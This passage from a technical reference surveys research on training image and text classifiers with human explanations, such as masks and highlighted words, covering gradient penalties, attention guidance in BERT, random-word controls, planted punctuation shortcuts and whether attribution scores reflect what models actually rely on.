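For a linear model, an explanation can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 1,000 features, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the explanation fixes the direction of the weights to within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Under their formula, the bound on R_n then falls to about a tenth. Since the bound is proportional to 1/√n, getting the same reduction from labels alone would take about 100 times as many labels.

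The result is less encouraging for networks with one hidden layer, because the explanation has to specify the whole gradient to within 2B/(3m), where m is the number of hidden units and B limits their total output weight. With 100 units and B = 10, this tolerance is 0.067. A person who marks a background as irrelevant gives much less information than the result requires.

The theorem holds even if the explanation is false. But if a false explanation excludes the best model, the first term on the right becomes the error of the best remaining model, which more labels cannot reduce. If the best model overall has an error rate of 5% and the best model consistent with the false explanation has an error rate of 8%, the bound never falls below 8%.

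The theory does need some regularity. If acceptable values at one input are unrelated to those at another, satisfying the constraint on explained examples is no evidence that the model will satisfy it on new ones. Pukdee and colleagues also found that the training method matters in practice. They trained small networks on a regression task with the exact gradients of the target function at 20 points. Their own method repeatedly finds a nearby model that obeys the constraint, then trains the main model to copy its answers on unlabelled data. It matched the gradients on new inputs better than a simple penalty close to the one Ross and colleagues use.

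### Wrong and incomplete marks

Under confounding, the training data cannot show that a mark is wrong. If an annotator marks the bird as irrelevant by mistake, the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λw₁² is zero at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1. The model then fits every label and satisfies the explanation while relying entirely on the background. If the mask is so large that it covers both features, each gets a weight of 1/3 when λ = 1, so the explanation weakens the model's response without favouring either feature.

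Ghitu and colleagues tested such errors by corrupting the masks for their own method. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because they also suppressed relevant features. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, but masks that were too small had little effect. The version with a guaranteed bound kept its accuracy on the decoy digits as long as some images had masks, while the ordinary gradient penalty got worse quickly as masks became scarce. They advise improving the quality of masks before adding more.

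Methods that learn from highlighted text differ in how they treat unmarked words. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators that they didn't need to mark everything, and four annotators' averages ranged from 5 to 11 phrases per review. Only about 40% of the phrases marked by the most thorough annotator overlapped with any marked by the least thorough one. In Zaidan and colleagues' method, an overlooked phrase only means one fewer contrast example. But a gradient penalty might treat all unmarked words as irrelevant, which would discourage the model from using every reason the annotator overlooked. A follow-up, *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), described marking as a partly random choice by someone who knows the right classifier, which allows for such omissions.

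A mask can also be accurate but cover only one of several shortcuts. In the skin images, the masks mark only the coloured patches, but Heo and colleagues suspect that the scale of the images with patches also makes them easier to classify. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the patch shortcut, since the absence of a patch is a clue to cancer in this dataset. The best combined method reached only 70.4% on the cancerous images. Ghitu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another.

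People cannot mark some shortcuts by location because they are not confined to one part of the image. In the garment experiments, the tint covered both the garment and the background, so even a correct outline could not separate the tint from the garment, and training on the garment alone gave smaller and less consistent improvements.

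## Guiding text classifiers towards highlighted words

A shortcut in text is often a separate word or punctuation mark, which a person can leave unhighlighted, whereas an outline on an image cannot separate a tint from a garment. Most recent studies of highlighted text guide the classifier's *attention* rather than using gradient penalties or constraints on answers.

A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, processes text in layers. Each layer gives every token a new vector, partly by taking a weighted average of vectors from the layer below. These weights are called attention. BERT also puts a special token, here called the classification token, at the start of the text and predicts the label from that token's final vector. Guidance adds a penalty when the classification token's attention does not match the highlights.

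### The same highlights as targets and as guidance

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared guidance with using the same highlights as multi-task targets. A teacher, either a person or a model, labels texts and highlights the words that explain each label. A student trains on the labels and highlights, then predicts the teacher's labels for new texts without highlights. The paper measures the explanations' value by how much they improve the student's accuracy.

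Because the student gets no highlights at test time, highlights that give away the label cannot inflate its score. Pruthi and colleagues checked this with trivial explanations, which marked the first few words of a text for one label and the next few for the other. These explanations reveal the label perfectly, but students trained with them did no better than students trained without explanations.

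With people as teachers, the design amounts to ordinary training on human labels and highlights. Pruthi and colleagues used the film reviews from Zaidan and colleagues and a BERT student. The two losses are

guidance: −log p(y | x) + λ KL(e ‖ a)

target: −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x).

In the first, e gives the highlighted words weights that sum to 1, and a is the classification token's attention in the last layer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. In the second, an extra output, which shares all of BERT with the label output, predicts whether the annotator highlighted each word.

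| Training | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Highlights as target | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Highlights as guidance | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

Guidance helped more at every training-set size than adding an output that predicts the highlights. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that a student needs more examples before it can learn to predict highlights. Another possible reason is that guidance affects how the model forms the vector it uses to predict the label, while the extra output uses the vectors of the other words, which the label output doesn't have to use.

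A question-answering task gave a similar result. Its explanations pair a phrase in the question with the phrase in the passage that refers to the same thing. With 500 examples, the student's F1 score was 28.9 without explanations, 29.7 with the marked words as targets and 31.2 with attention guidance. The largest gain came when the guidance also used the pairing, which is lost when an explanation is reduced to a set of marked words. Training attention to run from each question phrase to its partner raised the score to 37.3.

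The benefit shrinks with more training data. When the teacher was a model trained for the same task, guidance with pairs added 7.9 points at 250 examples and 0.6 at 16,000. None of these tests shows what the students relied on, because the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts.

### Gains on unfamiliar data

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey and colleagues tested whether guidance makes a classifier more robust on unfamiliar data. They trained BERT on all of e-SNLI and guided three of the 12 *heads* in its last layer (each head is a separate set of attention weights). Averaged over 25 runs, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on the ordinary test set and from 79.4% to 80.2% on the hard examples, which a model given only the hypothesis had got wrong. It rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points on sentence pairs from other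 sources and by 1.6 points on HANS, but did not improve on ANLI, another difficult test.

The gains are small but well measured, and they suggest that the guided model learned to use features that carry over better to new data. Its attention also shifted towards important words in the premise, but training rewarded that shift, so it is weak evidence that the model's answers depended more on those words.

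### Guided and unguided attributions

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for better evidence of whether the model relies more on the highlighted words. They distinguish *guided attributions*, which training pushes towards the highlights, from *unguided attributions*, which a different method produces for the same model after training. If the model does rely more on the highlighted words, its unguided attributions should move towards them too.

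They trained a transformer on 6,920 short extracts from film reviews and tested it on four other collections of film, product and business reviews. They measured agreement with the highlights as the percentage chance that a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one, so a random ranking would get 50%.

The main unguided measure was DecompX, which splits each vector inside the network into the parts that came from each input word and follows those parts through all the layers. It can include the classification head, the final part of the network that chooses the label.

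The table gives averages over 15 runs, and the last column averages the F1 scores on the four other collections. "Tight" guidance is a stricter form of training, explained below.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | DecompX with head | F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 91.0 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 90.9 |
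| Attention guided, tight | 87.6 | 28.2 | 57.6 | 89.8 |
| Rollout guided, tight | 63.2 | 89.1 | 76.9 | 88.1 |

Ordinary guidance of the top layer's attention more than doubled its agreement with the highlights, from 35.6 to 78.6, while DecompX's agreement did not change. For most methods that were not themselves guided, a guided and an unguided model were about as similar as two unguided models from different runs. The main exception was ALTI, another method that covers the whole network, whose agreement rose from 59.0 to 64.5. Ferreira and colleagues consider this a small change.

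Guidance also slightly improved F1 on the other reviews, mainly by preventing bad runs. On one set of film reviews, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Across runs, models whose attributions agreed better with the highlights did not tend to do better on unfamiliar reviews.

### How one layer can satisfy the guidance

Top-layer attention is a *local* attribution because it describes a single layer. It assigns weights to the vectors that enter that layer, each of which already mixes information from many words. A *global* attribution traces the prediction back through all the layers to the input words.

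In a made-up example, a two-layer network reads a highlighted word, *wonderful*, and an unhighlighted one, *film*. In the lower layer, the vector for *wonderful* gives 80% of its attention to *film* and 20% to itself. In the top layer, the classification token gives all of its attention to the vector for *wonderful*. Top-layer attention then matches the highlight perfectly, even though much of that vector came from *film*.

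Attention rollout, a simple global method, combines the attention weights along every path from the top layer down to the words. Each transformer layer also passes its input vectors up unchanged, so rollout treats the layer as half attention and half copy. If the classification token attends only to itself in the lower layer, rollout gives weights of 0.5 to that token, 0.3 to *wonderful* and 0.2 to *film*, which shows that *film* contributes.

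A penalty on top-layer attention can therefore reach its minimum while the lower layers still collect information from any word in the text. This seems to have happened in the guided models, where agreement with the highlights improved only at the top layer. A penalty on rollout also acts on attention weights in the lower layers, so it is harder to satisfy without changing the model's computation.

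It is also harder to satisfy at all. With ordinary guidance, rollout barely moved, because Ferreira and colleagues added the two losses together and chose the settings that classified best. They then changed the problem to

minimise L_label subject to L_explanation ≤ b,

where b is close to the lowest explanation loss the network could reach when it trained on highlights alone. Under this tight constraint, guiding rollout raised agreement for every attribution they measured, including DecompX, from 58.5 to 76.9. Guiding top-layer attention just as tightly still left DecompX unchanged.

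The model that seems to have relied more on highlighted words was also less accurate. Its F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on test data from the same source as its training data, and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of the other collections. The quality of the highlights may partly explain the drop. Annotators had rated the sentiment of phrases, and a procedure then selected the smallest phrases that accounted for the rating, so the highlights may omit context that a classifier needs. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one task and one pretrained model.

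In a more recent example, from hate speech detection, attention matched human highlights more closely without having more influence on the model's predictions. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, guided a single attention head in BERT. The overlap between high-attention words and human highlights scored 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT and 0.120 for an earlier guided version. The researchers also removed the high-attention words from each post and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The drop was 0.417 for their model, 0.447 for ordinary BERT and 0.424 for the earlier guided version.

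So the new model displays words closer to those people would choose, but its predictions depend on those words no more than ordinary BERT's depend on the words it displays. The test removes different words for each model, so it can't show whether the human highlights themselves gained influence. On posts that mention identity groups, the new model was worse than ordinary BERT at separating toxic posts from normal ones (0.714 against 0.762, where 1 is perfect), but it missed fewer toxic posts.

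### Random words as a control

Guiding a model's attention might also help regardless of which words it is guided towards. To test this, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, guided attention towards random words. In each training text, they picked as many random words as people had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted words where possible. They tried five guidance losses on BERT and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same kind, with tasks in sentiment, hate speech and stance detection.

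Guiding a classifier towards random words often worked as well as guiding it towards human highlights. With 500 full-length film reviews and the KL loss, BERT's F1 score rose from 0.74 to 0.92 with either kind of guidance. On reviews of local businesses, which were not in the training data, it rose from 0.53 to 0.80 with human highlights and 0.78 with random words. Human highlights did better than random words with squared error (0.92 against 0.80) but worse with absolute error (0.81 against 0.92). These scores are averages of only three runs, and the unguided model's scores varied a lot.

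Herrewijnen and colleagues think guidance adds noise to training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its examples. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so a model could fit the training data only by memorising it. Unguided BERT began memorising the data after about 100 training steps, but the guided models did not. The guided models' training curves looked much the same whether they were guided towards words chosen by humans or at random.

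This may account for part of the gain that Pruthi and colleagues found with a few hundred reviews. They checked that highlight quality mattered by deleting marks at random, and students did worse as more marks were deleted (a correlation of −0.72). But deleting marks, unlike moving them to other words, does not test whether highlighting random words also helps.

Stacey and colleagues shuffled the highlights within each sentence, and accuracy fell to 89.5%, slightly below the 89.8% of the model without guidance. The amount of training data could explain why this result differs from Herrewijnen and colleagues'. Stacey and colleagues trained on about 550,000 examples, where memorisation is less of a problem and useless guidance only interferes with learning. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments, guidance helped most with 100 or 200 examples.

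### Human highlights and a planted cue

Random words were less useful when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and planted a punctuation cue in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They replaced full stops and question marks with exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks with question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on reviews with the cue, with the cue reversed and with the original punctuation.

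The reversed test measures reliance almost directly, because it changes the punctuation and keeps the words. These are BERT's F1 scores with the squared-error loss:

| Training reviews with cue | Test reviews | No guidance | Random words | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Cue reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 25% | Original punctuation | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Cue reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
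| 50% | Original punctuation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 75% | Cue reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 75% | Original punctuation | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The random selection excluded exclamation and question marks, so both kinds of guidance directed attention away from the cue. Only the human highlights directed attention towards words that express the reviewer's opinion, which appears to be why they helped.

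The guided models still relied heavily on punctuation. Even the best reversed-cue score in the table, 0.27, is far below the 0.90 that the same model reached with the original punctuation. At 75%, human highlights raised F1 on reviews without the cue from 0.55 to 0.83, so the model had learned much more about the language of film reviews. But it used that language mainly when the cue was missing, and followed the punctuation almost every time the cue was present.

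Ferreira and colleagues' account of the top layer may explain this. Herrewijnen and colleagues guided the last layer, so the lower layers could still carry information about punctuation into the vectors of the highlighted words. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tried rollout, which did not significantly change the results, but ordinary guidance of rollout had little effect in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments either.

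Squared error also gave BERT its best reversed-cue result at 25%. With the other four losses, guidance towards human highlights gave scores between 0.07 and 0.23, and guidance towards random words gave scores between 0.07 and 0.11. Stronger guidance reduced reliance on the cue further, but only when it used human highlights.

DeBERTa relied less on punctuation to begin with. With absolute error and 25% cues, its reversed-cue score was 0.51 without guidance, 0.52 with random words and 0.73 with human highlights. At 75%, the scores were 0.05, 0.20 and 0.37. The standard deviations at 25% were between 0.24 and 0.34, however, so three runs give only a rough idea of the effect. (With squared error, the paper prints the same DeBERTa scores for human and random words at every level, which may be a copying error.)

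### When attributions and behaviour disagree

Herrewijnen and colleagues also computed SHAP attributions, which come from hiding parts of the text and observing how the prediction changes. For BERT with 25% cues and squared error, their agreement with the human highlights (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.59 without guidance, 0.58 with guidance from human highlights and 0.56 with guidance from random words. With 75% cues, agreement was 0.54 without guidance and 0.55 with guidance from human highlights, although the two models' F1 on reviews with the original punctuation differed by 0.28.

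Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that guidance changes the model's decisions only subtly, that SHAP cannot detect such changes, or both. The agreement score may be a third explanation, because a model could largely stop using the planted punctuation marks without much effect on it. The score measures how often highlighted words rank above the rest, and the film reviews average 489 tokens, of which 33 are highlighted and 456 are not. If a review of that length contained 25 planted marks, and all of them dropped from above every highlighted word to below every one, the score would rise by only 25/456, or about 0.05 (this reference's own calculation).

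In Ferreira and colleagues' models, the guided attribution changed a great deal, but there was little sign that what the models relied on had changed. Herrewijnen and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which the models' behaviour changed but their SHAP values hardly reflected it.

Where the behavioural test and attribution scores conflict, the behavioural test deserves more weight because it measures reliance more directly. An unchanged attribution score is weaker evidence that nothing happened. But Ferreira and colleagues got similar results with several unguided attribution methods, and their extracts averaged only about 25 tokens, so a few words would affect the ranking more than in a full-length review. DecompX also registered a change when they tightly guided rollout, which shows that it could detect one.

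The findings are compatible if guidance matters mainly when the training data contain a strong shortcut. The model trained on ordinary film reviews may not have relied on any single shortcut, so rearranging its top layer may have been the easiest way to reduce the guidance loss. With planted punctuation, a model trained on labels alone could fit them without learning much about the words, and highlights pushed it to learn from the words. Ludan and colleagues similarly found that written explanations improved accuracy only when the spurious cue was strong. But Ferreira and colleagues planted no cue, and Herrewijnen and colleagues used no attribution method that follows words through the layers, so neither of these two studies ran the other's test.

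### Results across tasks and models

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens guided the last layer's attention in four models with 110 to 160 million parameters. BERT and ModernBERT process text in both directions, while Pythia and GPT-Neo process it from left to right. Their 14 task versions ranged from detecting hate speech to deciding whether a sentence contains a person's name.

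The average F1 score improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. In about ten of those, the improvement was consistent across the three runs. The table gives the guided model's F1 divided by the unguided model's, so 1.10 would be a 10% improvement.

| Task | BERT | ModernBERT | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, familiar topics | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Arguments, new topics | 1.14 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
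| Film reviews | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hate speech, words any annotator marked | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Hate speech, words all annotators marked | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The best sign of a useful change is BERT's F1 on new topics, which rose with guidance from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.81 that unguided BERT reached on familiar ones. The task is to recognise whether a sentence makes an argument, and a classifier can take a shortcut by learning the vocabulary of the training topics. But the other three models did slightly worse on new topics with guidance, and without a random-word control, it is unclear how much of BERT's gain depended on which words were highlighted.

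ModernBERT's large gain on hate speech started from a low baseline. Its F1 rose from 0.50 to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without guidance. The e-SNLI result is consistent with that of Stacey and colleagues, because an improvement as small as theirs would round to 1.00.

In hate speech classification, highlighting every word that any annotator marked worked at least as well as highlighting only the words that all of them marked. But in image experiments, masks that were too large did the most harm. Words that annotators disagree about may still carry some information about the label, while extra background in a mask usually does not.

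Kamp and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on the highlighted words by removing all the others and measuring the change in the label's probability. If guidance had made BERT and Pythia rely more on the highlighted words, this change should have been smaller. Instead, the average change was at least as large as before or varied more between tasks. The shortened texts are often ungrammatical, which can disturb a model's predictions, so the test could have missed a modest increase in reliance.
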